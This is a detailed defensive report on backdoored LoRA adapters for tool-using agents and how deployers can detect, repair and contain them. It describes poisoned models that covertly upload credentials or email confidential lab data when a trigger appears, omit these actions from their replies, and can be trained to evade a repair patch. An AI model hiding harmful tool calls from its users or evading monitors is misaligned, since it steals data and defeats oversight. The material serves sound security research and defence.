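| Average of all 18 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GTA (tool use) | 54.4 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |

A deployer who compared the poisoned model with the base would see lower scores for truthfulness and tool use, but the benign model scores nearly the same, so ordinary fine-tuning explains the drop. Of the four alignment tests, only BBQ shows a sizeable gap between the benign and poisoned models. For the 4-billion-parameter models that gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and the researchers trained only one benign model of each size, so the gap could be due to chance.

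Other individual scores were no more helpful. Among the smaller models, the poisoned one scored 11 points lower than the benign one on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 19 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A deployer wouldn't know which of these differences to worry about, and normally has no benign counterpart to compare with.

Benchmarks miss the backdoor because their ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. To expose SilentCall, a benchmark would have to put the year 2026 in the system message, give the model a shell tool and record every tool call. Benchmarks are still a good way to check whether an adapter does its advertised job.

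### Probing for a trigger

A tester can look for a backdoor directly by adding possible triggers to test inputs. Lelle did this for the prompt-injection filters, whose backdoor makes them label an injection as benign. The method works as follows:

1. The tester writes a list of short prefixes. Lelle used 21: the real trigger, five other citations of internet standards (RFCs), five citations of other technical authorities, five random phrases and five claims of authority.
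2. The tester puts each prefix in front of every injection in a test set and records the share that the filter lets through.
3. The tester calculates two statistics from those 21 rates. The mean attack rate is their average. The outlier gap is the highest rate minus the average.

The outlier gap is good at revealing a narrow backdoor, which responds to only one prefix. An adapter trained with 15 poisoned examples let through 28% of injections with its most effective prefix and 7% on average, a gap of 21 percentage points. The mean attack rate is more useful for a backdoor that responds to many prefixes. It was 30% for an adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples and almost zero for a clean one.

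Lelle tested both statistics on 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, then repeated the calculation with fewer prefixes. The table shows how many of the 30 poisoned adapters each statistic identified.

| Prefixes used | Outlier gap | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 (83%) | 26 (87%) |

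The tester didn't need the exact trigger because another RFC citation was close enough to set off the backdoor. Without any RFC citations, the method missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable.

None of the four clean adapters raised a false alarm, because Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear them all. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four and raising a false alarm. The thresholds were also very low. The outlier-gap threshold was about 2.5 percentage points, and with 60 test injections, a single answer changes a prefix's rate by 1.7 points.

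The same thresholds flagged every poisoned adapter that Lelle tested on other base models, six on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three on Llama. They cleared the one clean adapter tested on each model, but two clean adapters add little evidence about false alarms.

Results can be worse than the 83% to 87% rate. The list had no RFC citations, but it still included standards such as ISO 27001, which sometimes set off the stronger backdoors. When Lelle used the phrase about an admin token as the trigger, no other category of prefix resembled it, and the outlier gap failed entirely. A tester who has no idea what the trigger is should expect to miss backdoors of that kind.

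### Sampling at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues found a way to expose their backdoor without guessing the trigger. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The model gives every possible token a score z, and the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose that, on a prompt without the trigger and at a temperature of 1, the token that begins a malicious tool call is 100,000 times less likely than the token that ends the message. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to the square root of 100,000, or about 316. Once the model has started the malicious call, it may easily complete the rest, because it learned the command as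 one fixed sequence.

The researchers sampled replies to 1,000 prompts without the trigger and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. The six poisoned models produced the upload command in at most 0.6% of replies at the lowest temperature, 1.0% to 2.5% at a temperature of 1.5, and 2.1% to 4.1% at 2.0. The benign models never produced it in 12,000 trials at the two higher temperatures, because their training data did not contain the command.

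At these rates, a single run of each test prompt could easily miss the command. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once at a temperature of 2.0, a tester would need about 145 runs for the one of the six models that produced it least often and about 70 for the one that produced it most often, assuming the runs are independent.

Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the upload command by its text, which a deployer would not know in advance. They suggest a classifier that recognises dangerous calls but did not test this on other commands. High temperature also makes a model's ordinary tool calls worse, so a deployer must separate suspicious calls from a larger number of plain mistakes. An attacker can also make the method less effective by adding the optional reinforcement-learning stage, which did almost nothing for the attack itself but cut the smaller model's rate at a temperature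 of 2.0 from 3.0% to as low as 2.1%.

### Inspecting the weights

Poisoned training may change the overall pattern of an adapter's numbers. A test of that pattern needs no trigger and doesn't run the model. Lelle's best statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor:

1. For each matrix that the adapter corrects, multiply B by A to get the full correction. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has 196 such matrices.
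2. Square every number in the correction, add the squares and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, a measure of the correction's overall size.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the 196 results. A high value means that training changed some matrices much more than others.

Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of poisoned adapters caught against the share of clean adapters flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means that every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

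On the 34 adapters for the small Qwen model, the AUC was 1. The standard deviations ranged from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned adapters and from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean ones. The statistic also identified the six poisoned adapters that one or both probing statistics had missed without RFC citations. But the gap between the two groups is only about a third of the spread of the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as large relative to that spread.

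#### Where the statistic stops working

The result did not carry over to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the AUC fell to 0.65. This means that 49 of the 76 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter were in the right order. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried exceeded an AUC of 0.70. The best one flagged 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

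Variation between random training seeds explains most of the failure. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the larger model. Collecting more clean adapters would make the threshold more accurate but would not separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

On Llama, with three clean and three poisoned adapters, the standard deviation was again nearly useless (AUC 0.56), but the average norm and three other statistics separated the two groups perfectly. A statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one-in-ten chance of separating two groups of three, in one direction or the other, so one or two perfect scores among 19 statistics would be unsurprising. Four perfect scores are somewhat stronger evidence, though the four statistics measure similar things.

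The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged none of six rank-8 adapters, three of which were poisoned, and all of six rank-32 adapters, three of which were clean. A deployer can read the rank from the configuration file, but setting a threshold for that rank requires training several clean adapters at that rank on the same base model.

Even that may not be enough for a community adapter. All of Lelle's adapters trained for 200 steps with the same settings, but a stranger may have trained theirs for longer or with a higher learning rate. Either difference could change the norms more than poisoning does.

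The calculation should also include the factor α/r, which Lelle's formula leaves out. Lelle kept α at 16, so the factor was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. If the calculation omits this factor, a publisher can halve the statistic without changing the adapter's behavior by halving every number in B and doubling α.

### Classifiers and reference models

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate detector, which calculates five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output matrices in one late layer, 20 numbers in all. The statistics measure the size of each correction, how much of it lies in a single dominant direction, and whether a few entries are unusually large. A simple classifier then learns from these numbers to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

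For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. For each model, it correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. The clean adapters covered tasks from arithmetic to coding, so this is a broader test than Lelle's. However, zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6%.

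The poisoned adapters were less varied. All of them used one of two triggers, the letters "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the classifier had been trained on other adapters with the same triggers. They also appear to modify the attention matrices of only one layer, while many community adapters modify several kinds of matrix in every layer. The paper assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

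This detector is based on the idea that a backdoor concentrates the correction in one direction. Measurements by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues supported this, but Lelle found that measures of such concentration did little better than chance. The training tasks may account for the difference, because an adapter that learns to print a fixed word such as "HACKED" may need only one strong direction. In some of the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano's team could find that word by translating the dominant direction back into tokens. The word ranked about fifth on average with 5% poisoned data, but was usually absent from the top 20 with 1%.

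PEFTGuard also trains a classifier, but on the adapter weights themselves instead of a short list of statistics about them. It missed all of Chen and colleagues' blended adapters for four tasks. Nobody seems to have tried the 20-number detector on the same adapters.

Pallakonda and colleagues instead trained a benign reference model. They measured how far each weight matrix had moved from the base model, using the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its values before and after fine-tuning (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had moved 2.2 times as far as its benign counterpart, and the 8-billion-parameter model 1.5 times as far. The difference remained when the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps.

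The twin is essential because there is no general threshold. The benign 8-billion-parameter model had moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. Pallakonda and colleagues built the twin with the same training recipe and the same benign conversations. A deployer has neither for a stranger's adapter, and a dishonest publisher could misdescribe the recipe.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Best result | Main weakness |
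|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in norms | Several clean adapters for each base model and rank | AUC of 1 on the 1.5B Qwen model | AUC of 0.65 on the 7B model |
| Twenty-number classifier | Hundreds of labelled adapters for each base model | No errors on 100 adapters for each of three models | Only two triggers, and no attempt at evasion |
| PEFTGuard | A classifier trained on labelled adapters | Not compared on the same adapters | Missed the blended adapters for four tasks |
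| Benign reference model | The suspect's training recipe and similar clean data | Poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far | Tested on one attack, and the recipe may be false |

A hub could train hundreds of reference adapters for the most popular base models. A single deployer's time is better spent on behavioural tests, since Lelle's thresholds at least carried over to two other models.

### Repair without retraining

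If an adapter looks suspicious but nobody can find the trigger, the deployer may want to repair it instead of giving it up. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, propose a way to do this that leaves the weights of both the adapter and the base model unchanged. It assumes that the base model is clean and corrects the model's internal activity while it runs:

1. The software runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and records the numbers passing through each of the last eight layers. The average difference between the two sets of prompts gives a "refusal direction", which is associated with declining a request.
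2. It does the same with the adapter attached. In the researchers' example, five poisoned adapters had shifted this direction further than one clean adapter had.
3. Each time the model generates text, the software adds a fixed vector at each of those layers. Most of it points in the base model's refusal direction, and a smaller part adjusts for the adapter.

The researchers tested the patch on five kinds of backdoor, each activated by a different type of trigger: a fixed word, a hidden instruction linked to a topic, a context such as a date, a combination of several triggers, or any one of several triggers. The adapters' official task was solving school mathematics problems, but each backdoor, when triggered, made the model comply with harmful requests. The table compares the patch's average attack success rates with those of three older defences: further training on clean data, removing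 some of the weights (Fine-Pruning), and training neighbouring layers to behave consistently (CROW).

| Base model | No defence | Further training | Fine-Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 78% | 80% | 75% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 73% | 75% | 72% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 50% |

The older defences had almost no effect. LoRA-Patch cut the attack success rate by a third to a half, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by only one to two percentage points. The benefit was smaller on adapters for a common-sense quiz, where the rate with Mistral fell only from 79% to 71%. Using general instructions instead of mathematics problems as the harmless prompts lowered the average rate on Llama-3-8B from 39% to 23%, so a deployer may not need task-specific data.

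Building the patch took 15 seconds and 23 GB of graphics memory on Llama-3-8B, compared with 83 seconds and 24 GB for CROW. The server also has to apply the patch during every request, and a standard vLLM set-up would probably need extra code for this. When the researchers applied the patch to all layers instead of the last eight, the model's accuracy dropped to zero.

An attacker who expects the patch can weaken it by training the adapter to keep the base model's refusal directions. This reduced the patch's average relative benefit from 56% to 22%. Even when attackers didn't do this, 39% to 50% of triggered requests still succeeded in the main test, which is far too many for a backdoor that could send out customer records.

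The patch is also unlikely to stop a hidden tool call. It strengthens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a hidden tool call can occur during a harmless one, such as when a researcher asks for help with a report. Huo and colleagues did not test agents. A deployer who suspects that an adapter misuses tools should remove it, and can treat this kind of patch as an extra precaution for chatbots.

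### What an alarm means

The problem of false alarms, introduced earlier, remains even with a much lower false-positive rate. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned. The detector catches 85% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
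| Total | 108.4 | 9,891.6 | 10,000 |

Of the 108.4 alarms, 8.5 are real, or about 8%. A flag therefore raises an adapter's chance of being poisoned from one in 1,000 to about 8%, but the adapter is still probably harmless. An adapter that passes has about one chance in 6,600 of being poisoned. The starting figure of 10 poisoned adapters in 10,000 is invented, since nobody knows the true rate.

A second test on the flagged adapters could help separate the poisoned ones from the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about seven poisoned adapters and one harmless one would still be flagged, but the two tests together would miss nearly three of the ten poisoned adapters. Real tests are unlikely to be so independent. Lelle's probing and weight scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, so adapters that scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

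A company can act on weaker evidence than a hub can. If it has several adapters to choose from, it loses little by rejecting a harmless one, but a hub that removed 100 harmless adapters would be unfair to their publishers. A hub could instead use the alarms to decide which adapters a person should examine.

The 1% false-positive rate is also more optimistic than it looks. A researcher would have to test about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 1%. Lelle had four clean adapters for the small Qwen model, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 for each base model.

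### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, no test that runs in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

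One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker adds a hidden check that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The attacker holds the private key and can sign an input by changing it slightly. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find one that makes it misbehave. This proof requires only that secure signatures exist, but it doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

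Another construction withstands a tester who has the complete model and its training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers it uses. Detecting this would require solving a problem related to those that some modern encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple kinds of model, such as one that passes its input through a layer of random features and trains just what comes after.

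How far these results apply to adapters is uncertain. A LoRA adapter can only adjust a language model's existing matrices, not add a new component, and the proofs don't show that such an adjustment could check a signature or that ordinary training would find it. The trained backdoors in Lelle's experiments were much cruder, and most responded to many phrases besides the intended trigger.

The result still means that no testing company can promise an efficient test that finds every backdoor in every kind of model, so a clean test is evidence about the inputs and patterns that the tester checked. A backdoor of this kind has to act when its trigger arrives, and the deployer can inspect the resulting tool call even if no earlier test could have predicted it.

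### A test set for a tool-using agent

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend stress-testing a model by varying its context, tools and temperature, and judging it by what it does. They don't specify how to design such a test, but a deployer can build a useful version in a few days.

The test should run the real LangGraph program with the same system prompt, chat template, server settings and adapter strength as the planned agent. Only the tools need to change, each replaced by a stub that records the call without carrying out the action and returns a believable result so that the run continues as usual. The deployer then writes about 50 tasks from the agent's everyday work, some with several steps, and lists the tool calls each should need.

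The following plan comes to 1,115 runs. The numbers are a starting point, not an established standard.

| Group of tests | What varies | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 50 tasks with normal settings | 50 |
| Dates | One short task for every day of the coming year | 365 |
| Sensitive topics | 20 tasks, each with 5 kinds of invented confidential data | 100 |
| Deployment details | 10 tasks, each with 10 accounts, regions or project names | 100 |
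| Unusual wording | 10 tasks, each with 20 prefixes, including technical citations | 200 |
| High temperature | 50 tasks, 3 times each at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 | 300 |

Most test groups cover many conditions with a few runs each, because the strongest backdoors act almost every time their trigger appears. SilentCall's year trigger, for instance, would show up on nearly every date in 2026. The high-temperature group needs many runs because it is meant to catch rare leaks that occur without the trigger. Its 150 runs at a temperature of 2.0 would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing any of the six SilentCall models.

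The invented confidential data should resemble what the agent will handle. A pharmaceutical company would invent compound codes and assay results, which would probably trigger the backdoor in Kaplan's laboratory assistant. A law firm should instead invent client names and contract drafts.

A script can score the results by comparing each run's recorded calls with the list for its task. It should flag any call the task didn't need. It should also flag any email address, web address or storage location that doesn't appear in the prompt, an earlier tool result or the company's list of approved destinations. The agent's written reply should not count as evidence, because the SilentCall models almost never mentioned the upload.

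For each flagged call, the tester repeats the run several times with the adapter and several times with the base model alone. If the unexpected call appears only with the adapter, the deployer should reject the adapter, even if the call could be an innocent mistake. If the base model also makes the call, the fault lies in the base model, the prompt or the tools, and changing the adapter won't fix it.

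The deployer should keep the tasks and invented data private, because a publisher who had them could train an adapter to pass. The deployer also needs to rerun the tests after changing the base model, the chat template or the adapter's strength, and before giving the agent a new tool. For example, a test where the agent has only a calendar can't detect an adapter that makes the agent misuse a command shell.

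## Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

An adapter can pass every test and still be poisoned, so a deployer also needs the software around the model to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. A system prompt instruction never to email outsiders is not enough, because the poisoned weights determine whether the model follows it.

Kaplan's laboratory assistant is a good test case. Its backdoor emails confidential data to an address at mednexus-collab.net, while the legitimate email to Priya in Red Hat's reproduction went to lab.internal. A good limit would block the first email and still deliver the second.

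### Tools and credentials

Removing the email tool would stop this theft, but the researcher would then have to write to Priya without help. A milder option is a tool that only saves drafts, so the model still writes the email but the researcher sends it. A draft addressed to a stranger would stay in the drafts folder until the researcher noticed and deleted it.

The deployer should check whether the remaining tools can also leak data. A search query goes to whoever runs the search engine, so it can carry assay results out of the company. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which backdoored agents leaked users' data through disguised retrieval calls. Limiting search to the laboratory's own documents prevents leaks to an outside search engine, but the assistant can then no longer look up published research. The chat window can also leak data if it loads images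 from the web automatically, because the model can write the data into an image's address.

Each remaining tool should have its own account with only the permissions it needs. An email account that can send messages but not read them prevents a poisoned agent from reading old correspondence. This restriction doesn't stop Kaplan's backdoor, because the researcher pasted the data into the conversation and the account is allowed to send email. It also prevents the agent from handling some useful requests, such as finding Priya's last message.

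Narrow credentials help more against SilentCall, whose hidden command uploads the machine's environment variables with Amazon's command-line program. That program uses whatever Amazon credentials are on the machine. If those credentials allowed writing only to the company's own storage, Amazon would reject the upload. Keeping passwords out of the environment variables also leaves much less to steal.

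### Permitted recipients and hosts

A list of permitted recipients suits the laboratory case best. Before sending, the email function checks every address, including CC and BCC addresses, and refuses the whole message if any address is not on the list. If the list contains only the domain lab.internal, Priya still gets her email, but the stranger gets nothing. The function has to compare the complete domain, because anyone could register a longer name that contains "lab.internal".

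This list would also block emails to contract laboratories, journals and regulators. A more flexible rule would accept an outside address if it is in the company's directory or the researcher typed it. Nobody typed the address in Kaplan's example, so this rule would stop that email too. The rule is weaker when the researcher pastes in a long email thread, because every address in the thread looks as if the researcher typed it.

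Neither version stops the agent from sending confidential data to the wrong colleague, or to a colleague whose account forwards mail elsewhere. The list also needs protection, because a poisoned model can add the attacker's address if the agent has a tool that can edit the list. The company's mail server can enforce the same rule on the agent's account, and that check would still work if hostile code were running in the agent's process.

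For tools that fetch web pages or call other services, the equivalent is a list of permitted hosts. A host name can be too broad, because many companies store files with Amazon and an attacker can rent storage from the same service. A rule that permits the service's host name would also permit SilentCall's upload, so the rule has to specify the company's own storage area as well.

### Blocked outbound traffic

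A firewall that allows only approved outbound connections stops programs on the agent's machine from contacting an attacker's server directly, even if a tool's own checks have a bug. However, developers have to request a new rule for every new website or service the agent needs.

The firewall would probably not stop the laboratory theft. The agent passes its email to the company's mail server, which has to be on the approved list, and that server delivers it to the stranger. The firewall has no basis for distinguishing that connection from the one that carried Priya's email.

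Red Hat claims that its network policy would block the outbound email, but the sample policy in the post covers only incoming connections to the vLLM server. An outbound rule for that server wouldn't help, because the agent sends the email and usually runs somewhere else. The outbound rules have to apply to the agent and its tools. Standard Kubernetes network policies filter by address and port, so a deployer who wants to filter by host name needs a proxy or an extended firewall.

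### A sandbox for commands

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, in which the agent runs commands. It should contain a copy of the files the task needs but no passwords, and it should have no network connection. The deployer should delete the sandbox after each task. SilentCall's command could still run there, but it would have no secrets to collect and no way to upload anything.

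The laboratory assistant has no command tool, so a sandbox would not affect its email. A sandbox would help if the laboratory added a tool for analysing assay files with Python. It could let the code read one file while blocking access to the researcher's other documents and the internet.

Some useful work needs more access. A coding agent without a network connection can't download packages, and one without credentials can't test its code against a real database. The sandbox also can't check whether the agent's output is safe. If a poisoned coding model writes a patch with a hidden security flaw, a developer may copy the patch into the company's product, where the sandbox offers no protection.

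### Pausing for a person in LangGraph

Some actions are too useful to forbid and too risky to allow automatically. For these, the agent can wait for a person's approval. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how LangGraph does this:

1. A node calls the function `interrupt()` with the information a reviewer needs.
2. LangGraph saves the state and stops the run. It waits indefinitely, so a request that nobody answers never goes through.
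3. The application shows the information to the reviewer.
4. The application restarts the run with the reviewer's answer and the same thread ID. The node runs again from its beginning, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer.

The pause should come after the model has produced its tool calls and before any of them run. In the two-node agent, that means adding a third node:

```
model --- no tool call --------------------> end
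  |
  +------ all calls pass the rules --------> tools ---> model
  |
  +------ a call needs approval -----------> approval

|-- yes --> tools ---> model

+-- no ---> model
```

In Python, the main parts are the edge after the model node and the approval node:

```python
def route(state):
    calls = state["messages"][-1].tool_calls
    if not calls:
        return END
    if any(needs_approval(call) for call in calls):
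        return "approval"
    return "tools"

def approval(state) -> Command[Literal["tools", "model"]]:
    calls = state["messages"][-1].tool_calls
    if interrupt({"calls": calls}) is True:      # exact names and arguments
        return Command(goto="tools")
    refusals = [
        ToolMessage("A reviewer rejected this call.", tool_call_id=call["id"])
        for call in calls
    ]
    return Command(goto="model", update={"messages": refusals})
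```

The developer writes `needs_approval`, which for the laboratory could return true for any email to an outside address. Any answer other than an explicit "true" counts as a refusal of every call in the message.

LangChain also shows a simpler arrangement that puts the pause inside the email function. This keeps the rule and the tool together, but it can cause a tool to run twice when the model requests several at once. In LangChain's example, the tool node runs the calls one after another. If it runs a command and then pauses at the email, the whole node restarts after the approval and runs the command again. A separate approval node avoids this by pausing before any of the calls run.

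Error handling can also disable the pause. LangGraph pauses the run by raising a Python exception, so a function that catches every exception catches this one too and may go on to send the email. LangChain warns developers not to wrap `interrupt()` in code that catches every exception.

#### The ready-made version

Developers who build an agent with LangChain's `create_agent` function can add human approval without writing a node. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a component that takes a list of tools and pauses when the model calls one of them. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it or respond in place of the tool. Reviewers shouldn't use the last option for refusals, because the model receives the response as a successful result.

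A tool that is missing from the list runs without a pause. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to update the list, the model can use it freely, so it is worth comparing the list with the agent's tools at start-up.

The optional `when` setting lets the developer pause the agent only for certain arguments, such as an outside recipient. LangChain runs this check again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed to "no approval needed", the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, suppose the check looks up a shared list of partners. If a colleague adds a new address to the list before the agent resumes, an email to that address goes out even though the reviewer rejected it. The check should therefore depend only on the call itself. The hand-written graph above doesn't have this problem because LangGraph reruns the approval node but not the edge that led to it.

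By default, the component collects all the calls in a model response that need approval and presents them together. LangChain describes the same behavior in the JavaScript version. SilentCall usually issues its upload in the same message as the command the user wanted, so a reviewer could easily approve both after reading only one. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, presents each call separately and requires `langchain` 1.4.6 or later.

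#### What the reviewer needs to see

The approval request has to show the actual tool call with all its arguments. For an email, that means every recipient, the subject and the full text. A short description written by the model can't replace this, because a poisoned model can leave out the harmful part, as the SilentCall models did.

LangChain's component shows the tool's name and arguments by default and lets developers replace this description. Ordinary code should build any replacement description from the arguments. Long commands should appear in full, since shortening them might cut off the upload address.

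Showing the user's request beside the call also helps. An email to mednexus-collab.net might look normal to an IT administrator who doesn't know the laboratory's partners, but it looks strange next to a request for help with the stability section of a report. The researcher who made the request is probably the best person to review the call.

### When approval becomes automatic

Pallakonda and colleagues write that users may check each tool call at first, but that they switch to automatic approval after many correct results and then read only the agent's summary. This is plausible, but the paper presents no measurements. The task and the design of the approval screen probably affect how quickly this happens and how many harmful calls reviewers then miss.

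Reviewers might stop reading approval requests if nearly all of them are legitimate. Suppose 20 researchers each send 10 emails a day through the assistant, and every email needs approval. That makes 4,000 requests over 20 working days. If the backdoor acts once in that time, the other 3,999 requests should be approved.

A recipient rule can remove most of these requests. If 95% of the emails go to colleagues and the software sends those without approval, 200 requests remain in the month, or one every two working days for each researcher. Because a request is then unusual, it is more likely to get the researcher's attention.

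If the approval screen has an "always allow" button that covers all email, one click effectively removes the limit. Limiting the button to one recipient means that email to an unfamiliar address still needs review. A company can check whether reviewers are reading the requests by recording how long each decision takes, or by occasionally inserting a fake request that they should reject. Rejections of real calls are worth investigating, because several in a row with the same unknown address would suggest a backdoor rather than ordinary model error.

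### A monitor that reads every tool call

Software can do some of this checking before a person gets involved. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor with two stages:

1. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool call alone and rates it safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. If the rating is critical, a larger language model, the judge, reads the conversation as well. It decides whether the call serves the user's request. The monitor blocks the call if the judge decides that it doesn't or gives an answer the software can't read.

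One stage checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, and the other checks the conversation to see whether the user asked for it. Deleting a folder, for example, is dangerous but fine if the user requested it. Checking for a request is a more specific task than those given to the general-purpose guardrails that failed in *Malice in Agentland*.

The test used 10,007 shell commands from the conversations used to train the SilentCall models. Of these, 6,826 were harmless and 3,181 were the malicious upload. The table adds the expected number of daily false alarms for 10,000 harmless calls a day, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by 10,000.

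| Monitor | Uploads caught | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Average delay in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 1,635 | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B judging critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 173 | 520 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B judging warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 445 | 764 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano judging critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 67 | 1,990 ms |
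| With Qwen3.5-0.8B judging critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 73 | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version in which Qwen3.5-2B judges only critical calls. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano caused fewer false alarms, but it is slower and requires sending conversations to an outside provider, which many users of open-weight models want to avoid. The smallest judge let through two uploads that the classifier had already flagged, so detection was worse with it than with no judge.

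In the recommended version, the classifier sent 42.9% of calls to the judge, a high share because almost a third of the calls in the test were malicious. With only harmless traffic, the share would fall to 16.35%. Judged calls take about 1.2 seconds and the rest only a few milliseconds, so the average delay would drop from 520 to about 200 milliseconds.

Reviewing 173 false alarms a day would take a person nearly three hours at one minute each, and if one real attack happened that day, only 1 alarm in 174 would be genuine. A company that sends them all to a reviewer recreates the problem of automatic approval. It could instead block the flagged calls and let the agent try another way, but about 1.7% of users' harmless calls would then fail. Some of the classifier's false alarms came from read-only commands that developers use every day, such as one that lists open files.

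#### What the 100% figure means

All 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor recognised this one command in many different conversations. The score is not an estimate of how many different attacks the monitor would catch, so Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval.

The classifier gave every upload almost exactly the same probability of being critical, 0.9969, so a cut-off of 0.99 would catch all of them and a cut-off of 0.999 would catch none. With varied attacks, the detection rate would normally fall more gradually as the cut-off rose.

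The classifier hadn't seen the upload command during training, which counts in its favour. But its training labels defined credential theft and transfers to an attacker's server as critical, so the command belonged to a category it had learned. Sending only critical calls to the judge works well only if the classifier rates the attack as critical. A malicious call rated "warning" would run without further checks.

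The test contained no emails. In the laboratory case, the classifier couldn't determine from the call alone whether mednexus-collab.net belonged to a thief or a research partner. The judge would probably do better, because the researcher had asked only for help with writing, but nobody appears to have tested this.

A deployer who tries this kind of monitor should set the judge's temperature to zero. In an earlier run at a temperature of 1, detection was lower, at 73%, and the false-positive rate was higher, at 29%. Reviewers should see the call itself alongside any explanation from the judge, because in one case Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked a call but cited a destination that was not in it. The judge also has to run on different weights from the agent, because a poisoned adapter that judges its own calls offers no protection.

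### Prompt-injection defences with a poisoned planner

How well a prompt injection defence also protects against a poisoned adapter depends on whether it trusts the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The table applies some common defences to the laboratory theft, and its entries are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Assumes an honest planner? | Effect on the laboratory theft |
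|---|---|---|
| Filtering hostile text from the input | Yes | None, because the trigger is the researcher's own data |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | Yes | None, because the conversation contains no outside text |
| Making a plan before reading outside text | Yes | None, because the poisoned model can put the email in the plan |
| Enforcing rules about where data may go | No | Blocks an email to an unapproved address |
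| Asking a person to approve the exact call | No | Stops the email if the person reads the request |
| Having another model judge the call | No, if it uses different weights | Might stop the email, but nobody has tested this |

Making a plan first is a strong defence against prompt injection. The planner sees only the user's request and fixes the list of actions, so a hostile web page that the agent reads later can't add a step that sends an email. But a poisoned planner can include that step in the original plan, and the software will treat it as authorised. Some of these designs also track where each piece of data came from and refuse to send confidential data to unapproved recipients. This check still works when the planner is poisoned, because ordinary software enforces it and the planner can't change the rule.

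A related defence uses two models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other has tools but never reads the text directly. This can help a great deal if the deployer uses the community adapter only in the model without tools. In the laboratory, the adapter could write the pharmacology text without tools while the unmodified base model handled email. LangGraph supports this with two model nodes, and a single vLLM server can serve both models under different names.

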